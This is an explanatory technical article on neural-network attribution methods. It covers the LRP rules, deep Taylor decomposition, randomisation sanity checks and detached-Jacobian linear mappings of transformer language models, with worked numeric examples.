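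*Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) interprets ε as a choice of reference point in a first-order Taylor expansion applied to each unit separately. The reference point is zero for the basic rule and slightly closer to the unit's actual inputs for the epsilon rule. For an active unit with sum z, the epsilon rule's reference point is the actual inputs multiplied by ε/(z + ε). With ε = 0.1 and z = 2, that is about 5% of the way from zero to the actual inputs.

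### Activation functions other than ReLU

The induction step used a property of ReLU only to replace aⱼ/zⱼ with the slope. For any other activation function f, the factor remains f(z)/z. Ancona and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that ε-LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, computed with the usual chain rule after replacing each activation's slope f′(z) with f(z)/z. Ordinary backpropagation software can therefore compute ε-LRP if you override the derivative of the activation function. The proof assumes a negligible ε and keeps the biases in the denominators.

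The two factors can be very different:

| Activation | Sum z | LRP factor f(z)/z | Slope f′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | 2 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | −0.01 | −49.75 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.82 | 0.50 |

(Tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped functions that level off at −1 and 1, and at 0 and 1. Softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smoothed ReLU.)

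Ancona and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that ε-LRP equals gradient times input for ReLU networks, because LRP's factor f(z)/z equals the gradient's factor f′(z) for ReLU. They also show that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a baseline of zeros if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, as with ReLU and tanh. When f(0) = 0, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. Using this average can be an advantage over gradient times input. At z = 2, for example, tanh is almost flat, so its slope is close to zero although the unit's output is 0.96. The LRP factor is 0.48, so the unit's inputs still receive credit for that output.

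Sigmoid and softplus cause serious problems for ε-LRP because they do not pass through zero. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, and ε-LRP attributes this 0.5 to the weighted inputs even if they are tiny. Near zero, only ε limits the size of the ratio f(z)/z. The ratio also has the wrong sign when z is negative, because it is then negative while a sigmoid's slope is always positive. In experiments on handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels, which the researchers suspect was caused by very large ratios near zero.

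One solution is to count f(0) as a bias and use (f(z) − f(0))/z instead. For the sigmoid at 0.01, this gives 0.25, the same as the slope to two decimals. Arras and colleagues similarly interpret the nonzero outputs of softmax when all its inputs are zero as a kind of bias, which explains why the relevance of a softmax layer's inputs need not add up to that of its outputs.

GELU passes through zero, and its ratio of output to input is Φ(z), the multiplier that Wróbel and colleagues use. For the GELU version of the example network, LRP therefore gives the same contributions as their method, 1.64 and 3.09, and differs from gradient times input. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves again that LRP and gradient times input are equivalent for networks of ReLU and max-pooling units. It reports that the equivalence does not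 hold for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier that uses GELU. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) implements the LRP rule for activations by treating the ratio as a constant when taking derivatives. Transformers also need this technique for other components.

### Leaving the biases out of the denominators

Published formulas for LRP differ in whether zⱼ includes the biases. Bach and colleagues include them in their main rule but leave them out of an introductory formula in the same paper. Koenen and Wright include them, while Binder and colleagues define zⱼ as the sum of the weighted inputs alone. An advantage of leaving them out is that the shares of a unit's inputs then add up to exactly 1, so no relevance goes to the biases and the input relevances add up to the output.

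In the example network, the weighted inputs of the output unit add up to 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. Of the output of 2.5, h₁ therefore gets 4/2 × 2.5 = 5 and h₂ gets −2/2 × 2.5 = −2.5. The next step gives:

| Unit | Weighted inputs | Relevance | To x₁ | To x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| h₂ | 2 − 1 = 1 | −2.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| h₃ | −2 + 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.5 | −1.67 | 4.17 |

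The total relevance is 2.5 in every layer, so conservation holds exactly. But x₁ now has negative relevance, even though raising x₁ raises the output and x₁ gets a positive number from all the methods compared earlier.

The sign reverses because leaving the biases out of the denominators changes the factors in the modified gradient. Each unit's factor becomes its value divided by the sum of its weighted inputs, which is 2/3 for h₁, 2 for h₂ and 2.5/2 = 1.25 for the output unit, instead of 1 for all three. The coefficient of x₁ is then 1.25 × (2 × 2/3 − 1 × 2) = −0.83 instead of 1, because the factor for h₁ shrinks the positive path and the factor for h₂ doubles the negative one.

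The error can be far larger, even within the same linear region. At (1.1, 1), the weighted inputs of h₂ add up to 0.1, and the bias adds the remaining 1 to give a sum of 1.1. Leaving out the biases gives the inputs relevances of −15.9 and 17.5 for an output of 1.6, whereas keeping them gives 1.1 and 3, with −2.5 for the biases. An ε of 0.01 would barely help, because it would only raise the denominator for h₂ from 0.1 to 0.11.

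Bach and colleagues also mention keeping the biases in the denominators and redistributing the relevance they absorb among the unit's inputs. Dividing it equally at every unit gives 1.17 for x₁ and 1.33 for x₂. These also add up to 2.5, so one cannot tell from the total which version a program uses. In a network without biases, all three versions give the same result.

### What the equivalence means for LRP

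Kindermans and colleagues conclude that, in ReLU and max-pooling networks, the basic rule gives a valid decomposition of the function the network computes. Conservation alone would not establish this, as the −1.67 for x₁ shows.

The basic rule also shares the weaknesses of gradient times input in these networks. It assigns no relevance to saturated inputs, depends on where the input scale has its zero, and can jump at the boundary between two linear regions. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00001 while explaining the predictions of VGG-16, the basic rule's heatmap changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules they tested. The change is small, but the gap between the rules fits their proof that the basic rule jumps where a ReLU switches on or off.

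Noise in the data causes a different problem. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units on handwritten digits and added increasing amounts of noise. Without noise, the basic rule gave crisp heatmaps, partly because the background pixels were 0 and so received no relevance. The heatmaps got worse as the noise increased, while maps of the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. They attribute this to the rule implicitly treating the whole input as signal. If noise changes a pixel from 0 to 0.3, the pixel receives 0.3 times its derivative, whether or not it carries information about the digit.

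In the lower layers of deep image classifiers, the gradient changes so quickly between nearby inputs that the basic rule produces noisy heatmaps. In their chapter, Samek, Arras and colleagues therefore recommend using the basic rule only where the function is simple, such as in the top few layers, and using rules that deliberately depart from the gradient lower down.

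## LRP rules that give different answers

The basic rule can give a single input far more relevance than the unit itself has. Suppose two inputs add 10 and −9 to a unit's sum of 1. The first gets 10 times the unit's relevance and the second gets −9 times as much. If this happens in layer after layer of a deep image classifier, the pixels end up with large positive and negative values that mostly cancel in the total, and the heatmap looks like noise. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, list noisy gradients among the reasons LRP's developers gave for not expanding the whole network around one point. They think the more general problem is that the linear regions are tiny.

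The LRP rules that replaced the basic one in image work give less weight to negative terms. They still aim to conserve relevance, but their results no longer equal gradient times input and can rank the features differently.

### The alpha-beta, z-plus and gamma rules

Let zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the term that unit i adds to the sum of unit j. Let zᵢⱼ⁺ be the same term if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and let zᵢⱼ⁻ be the term if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The alpha-beta rule of Bach and colleagues normalises the two groups separately:

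Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

A common choice is α = 2 and β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, only the positive terms remain, which gives the z-plus rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

The gamma rule, which dates from 2019, keeps the negative terms but enlarges the positive ones:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ (zₖⱼ + γzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the z-plus rule.

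Formulas also differ in how they treat biases. *Playing the network backward* adds positive biases to the positive denominator and negative biases to the negative denominator. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) leaves biases out, as do the calculations below.

At (2, 1), the terms of the example network's output are 4 from h₁ and −2 from h₂. Under the z-plus rule, h₁ therefore gets the whole 2.5 and h₂ gets nothing. The weighted inputs of h₁ are 2 and 1, so x₁ gets 1.67 and x₂ gets 0.83. With γ = 1 the positive terms double, so the output's terms become 8 and −2, and h₁ gets 8/6 of 2.5. Continuing down to the inputs gives:

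| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (γ = 0) | 5 | −2.5 | −1.67 | 4.17 |
| γ = 0.25 | 4.17 | −1.67 | 0 | 2.5 |
| γ = 1 | 3.33 | −0.83 | 1.11 | 1.39 |
| γ = 10 | 2.62 | −0.12 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| z-plus | 2.5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

In every row, the relevances of x₁ and x₂ add up to 2.5. As γ increases, the relevance of x₁ changes from negative to positive at γ = 0.25 and overtakes that of x₂ at about γ = 1.32. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all gave x₂ the larger share. The z-plus rule reverses the order because it ignores h₂, which lowers the output. Since x₁ raises h₂ and x₂ lowers it, including h₂ reduces the relevance of x₁ and increases that of x₂.

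The alpha-beta rule also doesn't always conserve relevance, because α − β = 1 is enough only if a unit has both positive and negative terms. The weighted inputs of h₁ are both positive, so with α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ has a relevance of 5 but passes on 10. The network's inputs then get 1.67 and 5.83, a total of 7.5. If a program makes h₁ pass on exactly 5, they get −1.67 and 4.17, as they do under the basic rule.

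That match is partly due to how the two rules are related. If a unit's positive terms add up to P and its negative terms to −N, with P larger than N, the basic rule without biases is the alpha-beta rule with β = N/(P − N). For both the output unit and h₂, P is twice N, so β is 1. For the unit with terms of 10 and −9, β is 9. Fixing β at 0 or 1 for all units therefore limits how much relevance can grow when terms nearly cancel.

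These rules also depend on how the network is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) recalls that LRP can explain two networks differently even when they compute the same function. The pair of networks used to show this problem in DeepLIFT is also an example here. Both output 1 at (x₁, x₂) = (3, 1). With γ = 1, x₁ and x₂ get relevances of 1.2 and −0.2 in ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), but 1.33 and −0.33 in ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

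### Different rules at different depths

People rarely use one rule for the whole network. A common recipe applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers near the output and the alpha-beta or z-plus rule to the convolutional layers below. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) uses a more elaborate combination for VGG-16. It applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers and the gamma rule to the convolutional layers, with γ changing exponentially between 1 and 0.01 from layer to layer. The first layer gets a separate rule for pixels, which takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values into account.

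The network does not determine these settings. Binder, Weber and colleagues used γ values of at most 1, while Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan used 100 and 1,000. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a 2019 overview of LRP advises asking users which kind of explanation they find most understandable, which makes the choice of rule a matter of taste. Researchers can also choose settings by experiment. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that heatmaps become less faithful, as measured by removing pixels, when β is too high or γ is too low.

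### Deep Taylor decomposition

In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that people had chosen among the rules mainly by heuristics, and tried to give the rules a theoretical basis.

Their starting point is a first-order Taylor expansion. Take a root point x̃, which is an input where the function is zero. Then

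f(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ + error

with the derivatives taken at x̃. The terms of the sum are the relevances. Ideally, the root point is an image in which the object is missing and everything else is unchanged. Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and may fail, so deep Taylor decomposition looks for one root point per unit instead.

At (2, 1), the unit h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has the value 2. Its sum is zero anywhere on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and each point on that line divides the 2 differently:

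| Root point | How to reach it from (2, 1) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Take the shortest route | 1 | 1 |
| (0.67, 0.33) | Shrink both inputs by the same factor | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1) | Change only x₁ | 2 | 0 |

The first choice leads to what Montavon and colleagues call the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The second leads to the z-plus rule, which generally shrinks only the inputs with positive weights. They recommend the z-plus rule after a ReLU layer, where all values are zero or positive, because the root point then has no negative values either.

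They also want heatmaps without negative relevances, which they say means assuming the model is "devoid of contradictory evidence". The example network has contradictory evidence in h₂, and the z-plus rule leaves it out. Even together with conservation, this requirement doesn't determine the heatmap, since they note that a method that puts all the relevance on the first pixel would satisfy both.

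Deeper networks need another assumption, because expanding a hidden unit's relevance requires knowing how that relevance depends on the layer below. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance as the unit's value times a factor c, argue that c depends only weakly on the inputs, and treat it as constant. Under the z-plus rule, h₁ has a value of 2 and a relevance of 2.5 at (2, 1), so c is 1.25. At (3, 1) the value is 3 and the relevance is 3.5, so c falls to 1.17, although both inputs are in the same linear region.

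### Objections to the root points

Sixt and Landgraf's main objection concerns where the root points lie. A first-order expansion is exact only if the root point and the input are in the same linear region. Otherwise, its error is unbounded. They prove that expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge the region from which root points may be chosen, so deep Taylor decomposition still has the problem of tiny linear regions that it was supposed to avoid.

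The usual rules include no check that their root points satisfy this condition. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a random network with three layers and ten inputs. They tested whether the gradient at each root point equalled the gradient at the input, as it must if both points lie in the same linear region. Every rule they tried produced root points that failed this test. Some root points gave the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain that output. These results show that the rules do not guarantee the condition, but because the network was untrained, they do not show how often it fails in practice. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST also have very small linear regions, so there is little reason to expect the rules to satisfy the condition more often in trained networks.

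Montavon and colleagues required all biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root point. Sixt and Landgraf object that if every bias is −1, a ReLU layer outputs zero at the origin, but its gradient there is also zero. Any input that produces a positive output therefore lies in a different linear region.

They also examine what happens when the root points do satisfy the condition. If the root points stay fixed for small changes in the input, the whole procedure reduces to

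R(x) = R(x̃) + (x − x̃) · ∂f/∂x

with the product taken feature by feature. This is gradient times input measured from x̃ instead of zero, so the elaborate recursion adds nothing. If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the formula. One can then choose how they move so as to obtain any explanation at all. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory is too loose to justify a particular rule.

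This criticism undermines the proposed justification for the z-plus rule, but a rule can work well without a derivation. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, the transformer method AttnLRP still relies on deep Taylor decomposition for one of its rules.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) gives a derivation without root points, describing relevance in terms of walks that start at the output and move down one layer at a time. Under the z-plus rule, a player picks each next unit with a probability proportional to its positive term, and a pixel's relevance is the output times the probability of ending there. A second player takes over when the walk crosses a negative weight, which extends the description to the whole alpha-beta family. Deep Taylor decomposition had left the general alpha-beta rule unexplained. The new derivation shows what the rule computes,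 but not that these probabilities are a good measure of importance.

### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heatmap methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working backward, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. The random weights ruin the predictions, so a heatmap that explains the predictions should change. Two methods failed in their experiments, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, which Guided Grad-CAM builds on, sets negative values to zero as it passes the gradient back.

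Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many more methods fail, including the z-plus rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, and compared heatmaps from before and after they randomised convolutional layers. They measured similarity with SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. For the failing methods, SSIM stayed close to 1. The basic rule and DeepLIFT passed.

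They also ran a test in which they kept the network the same and changed only the class to explain. For one example photograph, they explained VGG-16's scores for both "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel". After they scaled both z-plus heatmaps to run from 0 to 1, the difference between them had an L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) of just 0.00037.

This also happens on a small scale in the example network. Suppose the network had a second output for another class, 0.5h₁ − 3h₂ + h₃ + 0.5, which equals −4.5 at (2, 1). Gradient times input gives −5 and 3.5, quite unlike the 2 and 3 for the first class. The z-plus rule gives −3 and −1.5, which are the earlier 1.67 and 0.83 multiplied by −1.8. Scaled to a standard range, the two z-plus heatmaps would look the same, except perhaps for a reversed sign. Sixt and colleagues sometimes saw a z-plus heatmap flip its sign when they randomised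 the last layer.

The pictures match here because h₁ is the only unit with a positive term in either output. Deep networks have many such units, so matching pictures there need a different explanation.

### Why the later layers stop mattering

Under the z-plus rule, each unit divides its relevance into shares that are never negative and add up to 1. Imagine a network with two units in every layer. Unit A passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while unit B passes on 40% and 60%. If the shares are the same in every layer, the relevance spreads as follows:

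| Layers passed | All relevance starts at A | All relevance starts at B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61 and 0.39 | 0.52 and 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two columns by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so after five layers it hardly matters where the relevance started. Similarly, the position of a random walk gradually stops depending on its starting point.

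At each layer, LRP multiplies the relevances by a matrix of shares, and the product of these matrices turns the relevances at the top into a heatmap. Each column of the product is the heatmap for relevance that starts at one unit. When all the columns point in the same direction, the product has rank one, and changing the relevances from the upper layers only rescales the heatmap.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The columns of the first matrix span a cone, and multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only produce vectors inside it. With each further multiplication, the cone narrows toward a single line. Their simulations suggest that the convergence is exponentially fast.

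Negative shares can stop the gap from shrinking. If A passed on 150% and −50% and B passed on −50% and 150%, the gap would double in each layer. The starting point would then have a growing influence on the result, but so would every small disturbance. Negative shares therefore make the basic rule noisy but also keep it sensitive to the later layers.

Sixt and colleagues tested how far this convergence goes in trained networks by feeding pairs of random relevance vectors into an upper layer and measuring the angle between the resulting vectors in lower layers. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. On the small network, the median for the z-plus rule exceeded 0.999999. Every method they tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99, although the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 converged less strongly on VGG-16. High values of α and β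 also made the heatmaps noisy.

Convolutions slow the process because each one mixes only nearby positions. With a mixed recipe that used the basic rule in the top layers of VGG-16 and the alpha-beta rule below, the heatmap did respond to random weights, but mostly by becoming stronger in some areas and weaker in others. Sixt and Landgraf compare this to a fixed picture behind a coarse grid. If the last convolutional layer has 8 × 8 positions, the layers above it can adjust the brightness of 64 areas but cannot change the details within them. In ResNet-50, the last convolutions cover a grid of only 7 × 7, so even a few of them mix information across most of the image, and the mixed recipe did not solve the problem.

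The convergence argument does not explain why the fixed heatmap often shows recognisable objects. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that these heatmaps represent the input information a network uses to make its decision, rather than scores for the inputs.

### What a randomisation test can show

Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, dispute the use of randomisation tests to rank methods. They found that guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did poorly in these tests but beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the parts of an image each method rated most relevant.

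Part of their explanation is that noise scores well on the test. SSIM depends on how two heatmaps vary together, so two unrelated random patterns score close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their low similarity may reflect noise rather than sensitivity to the weights.

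They also argue that a faithful heatmap should change only partly under the test. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above can use it, so the patch should stay irrelevant. Units with large values also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomised. Suppose two groups contain equally many units, and every value in one is at least ten times every value in the other. By Binder, Weber and colleagues' Theorem 2, the chance that the group with smaller values contributes more to a positive sum under random weights is about 3%.

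Residual connections preserve even more of the signal. When the researchers randomised one late convolution in ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The heatmap barely changed, which was the right result given how little the scores had changed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show only whether randomisation has an effect, and should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

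Their arguments against rankings are convincing, but they don't justify using the z-plus rule in every layer. The heatmaps for the cat and the dog were almost identical, and that comparison used a single trained network with no random weights. Arras and others had found that z-plus heatmaps highlighted the right objects in CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects. Sixt and Landgraf later repeated the comparison on CLEVR, training a network that answered 93% of the questions correctly and comparing 1,000 heatmaps. Explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one made no visible difference. Changing the question did, because this network combines the question with the image before its final layers. A heatmap can therefore mark the correct object without showing why the network preferred one answer to another.

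A heatmap may also hide differences in the calculation behind it. *Playing the network backward* compares the probabilities of whole walks through the network, not just where they end. This measure distinguishes trained from randomised networks even when their heatmaps look alike.

At the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan offered another reason for the low sensitivity to randomisation by proving limits on how large relevances can become. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, the z-plus rule keeps every value between 0 and 1, whatever the weights are. For β above zero, the limit also doesn't depend on the weights, but it grows exponentially with depth. In a network with 16 layers and β = 1, the permitted range is about 3.2 billion. The corresponding limit for the gradient contains the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices.

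Such limits matter when people average heatmaps over several altered copies of an image. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan made two such averages from separate sets of copies and measured the difference between them. With 25 noisy copies per average on ResNet-50, the difference was 337 times as large for gradient times input as for the z-plus rule, mostly because the two methods have different scales. When they scaled the averages to equal length, the difference for the squared gradient was 2.2 times as large as for the z-plus rule and about as large as for the alpha-beta rule with β = 1.

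The bounds explain why random weights cannot make z-plus relevances explode, but they don't determine the pattern, since two heatmaps with values between 0 and 1 can highlight entirely different pixels. The convergence to rank one better explains the near-identical patterns that Sixt and colleagues observed. Stable averages are not evidence of faithfulness either, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every image would also be stable.

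## Making the sum exact in transformers

Transformers multiply values that depend on the input by each other and divide by other values that depend on it, so gradient times input and the bias contributions do not add up to the output. The usual fix is to treat some of these values as constants when taking derivatives.

### Attention, normalisation and gates

A language model converts each token into an embedding and passes the embeddings through a stack of blocks. Every block computes an update for each token and adds it to that token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position, called the output embedding, into one logit for each possible next token.

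Attention lets each token get information from other tokens. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and softmax turns all the scores for a query into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The token with that query then receives a weighted average of the values, with the attention weights determining how much information comes from each token.

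Normalisation keeps the vectors at a steady size. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (2, 1) becomes (1.265, 0.632). LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, then divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation at inference, both compute the divisor from the current input.

A gated activation multiplies a number by a gate that also depends on the input. Swish, also known as SiLU, is z · sigmoid(z). The gate, sigmoid(z), is close to 0 when z is very negative and close to 1 when z is large and positive. SwiGLU, which Meta's Llama 3 models use, computes two weighted sums for each hidden unit, applies Swish to one and multiplies the result by the other.

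### Why the ordinary Jacobian fails

One can write each of these operations as A(x) · x, where A(x) is a number or matrix that depends on the input. The Jacobian times the input is the rate at which the output changes when one scales up the input. By the product rule, this rate is

A(x) · x + A′(x) · x

where A′(x) is the rate at which A itself changes under the same scaling. The first term is the output, and the second is an error. For a ReLU, A is the mask of ones and zeros, which stays the same when the scale changes slightly, so the error is zero. The other operations do have an error:

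| Operation | Output | Jacobian times input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Swish at 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 |
| Product of 2 and 3 | 6 | 12 |
| RMSNorm of (2, 1) | (1.265, 0.632) | (0, 0) |

Swish has the same mismatch as GELU. At z = 2 its gate is 0.88, but its slope is 1.09.

Gradient times input counts a product of two factors twice, because the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor. A SwiGLU unit has this error and a second one, because the derivative of Swish times its input doesn't equal its output. If the sum that enters the Swish is 2 and the other sum is 3, the unit outputs 5.28, but gradient times input assigns 6.54 to the first sum and 5.28 to the second.

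Gradient times input loses almost all relevance at a normalisation layer. Doubling a vector does not change its normalised version, so the rate of change under scaling is zero, and so is the Jacobian times the input. Some relevance survives only because software adds a small constant ε to the variance. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that the share that survives a LayerNorm is ε / (ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, this is about a millionth.

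In attention, a token's embedding affects the output through both its value and the attention weights. For example, a head might use one-number embeddings directly as keys and values. If two tokens have the embeddings 2 and 1, and a third token supplies a query of 1, the scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 1.73. Gradient times input, summed over all three tokens, gives 2.12 instead of 1.73.

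Ali and colleagues show that this excess is twice the covariance between the scores and the embeddings, with the attention weights as probabilities, multiplied by the derivative of the network's output with respect to the head's output. In the small head, the covariance is 0.197 and the excess is 0.39. Ali and colleagues expect some covariance in most heads because the model computes the scores from the embeddings. As a result, a plain gradient explanation gives some heads too much weight and others too little.

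### Freezing one factor

For an operation of the form A(x)x, holding A(x) constant at its value for the given input makes the sum exact. The derivative is then A, and multiplying it by the input gives exactly the output. The factor held constant is the gate in Swish, the denominator in normalisation, and the attention weights in attention. For a product of two sums, holding either factor constant makes the total correct.

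This takes very little code. PyTorch's detach() function returns a value unchanged, but the derivative calculation then treats it as a constant. The forward pass and the model's predictions stay the same. Ordinary gradient times input on the altered program then gives the repaired attributions. The program's matrix of derivatives is called the detached Jacobian.

The frozen gate of Swish, sigmoid(z), equals Swish(z)/z. ε-LRP uses this same factor, f(z)/z, in place of the slope, so freezing the gate is the same calculation as ε-LRP and as the multiplier of Wróbel and colleagues.

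The effect of freezing is clearest when the example network receives its inputs through an RMSNorm. The input (2, 1) then reaches the hidden layer as (1.265, 0.632). Units h₁ and h₂ are active as before, so the output is 1.265 + 1.897 − 2.5 = 0.662. The contributions of the original inputs are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivatives | −1.265 | 1.265 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
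| Denominator frozen | 1.265 | 1.897 | −2.5 | 0.662 |

Freezing the denominator restores the total but also changes x₁'s attribution from negative to positive. Without freezing, the attribution is negative because raising x₁ slightly lowers the output. It increases the denominator, which shrinks the contribution of x₂, and x₂ has three times the weight. The frozen version leaves out this effect.

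The frozen formula, 0.632x₁ + 1.897x₂ − 2.5, is therefore exact at (2, 1) but unreliable nearby. If x₁ rises to 2.2, the formula gives 0.789, but the actual output falls to 0.543. In a plain ReLU network, the formula would have stayed exact for this change because the same units remain active.

### One matrix for each token

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) froze the gates, denominators and attention weights of complete language models. This extends work by Elhage and colleagues (2021), who analysed small transformers as linear circuits with frozen attention, but only models without multilayer perceptrons or normalisation.

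For a sequence of tokens with embeddings x₀ to xₖ, the detached Jacobian consists of one matrix per token:

output embedding = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

An embedding in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries, so each J is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Each matrix multiplies only its own token's embedding, but its entries depend on the whole sequence. If the model adds another token to the text, even the first token's matrix changes. The formula has no bias term because many open-weight models have no biases in their linear layers.

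Golden checked the formula on models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B, and on several others. In double precision, the relative error was below 10⁻¹³. The ordinary Jacobian gave a result far from the actual output embedding. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and includes a compressed Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters. The formula follows from algebra, so the tiny error mainly confirms that the program freezes the right terms. Learning anything new about the models requires examining the contents of the matrices.

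To examine them, Golden used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of parts. Each part measures how much of one direction is present in the input and adds a proportional amount of one output direction. The singular values are the strengths of these parts. The stable rank, a common summary of these values, is the sum of their squares divided by the largest square. It equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero.

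Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. Golden concludes that the models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. But a matrix with a low stable rank can still have many small singular values. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of 2. The finding also concerns the frozen matrices, which leave out how the input sets the gates and attention weights.

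Golden translated the strongest directions into words by finding the tokens nearest to them. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions decoded to possible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to words from the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin", and to others with no clear connection to it.

The same analysis works at intermediate layers because the vector after any block is also an exact sum. Qwen 3 14B continues the prompt with "only". The words decoded from its early layers were unintelligible, but by layer 25 they included "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" became prominent in later layers.

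Golden compared Llama and Qwen on the 100 phrases and found related words from other languages in Qwen's directions for 38 of them. For example, "The fresh bread smelled" produced a list of Chinese words for smell and fragrance. For 21 phrases, the strongest direction in both models held common grammatical continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". These counts depend on a reader sorting lists of words into categories, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than as measurements.

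In a pilot experiment, Golden used the matrices to steer the text that models generate. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", then multiplied the embeddings of an unrelated prompt by this matrix and mixed the result into the same layer. Given a prompt about visiting Arizona, Llama 3.1 8B wrote about a plan to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge". Qwen 3 8B described a painting of the bridge, and Gemma 3 12B invented a Broadway show named after it.

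Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture meaning, but one example per model is weak evidence, and there is a simpler explanation. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 turns almost any input into a multiple of the same output vector, so multiplying a new prompt by it may do little more than add a fixed "Bridge" vector, as ordinary steering does.

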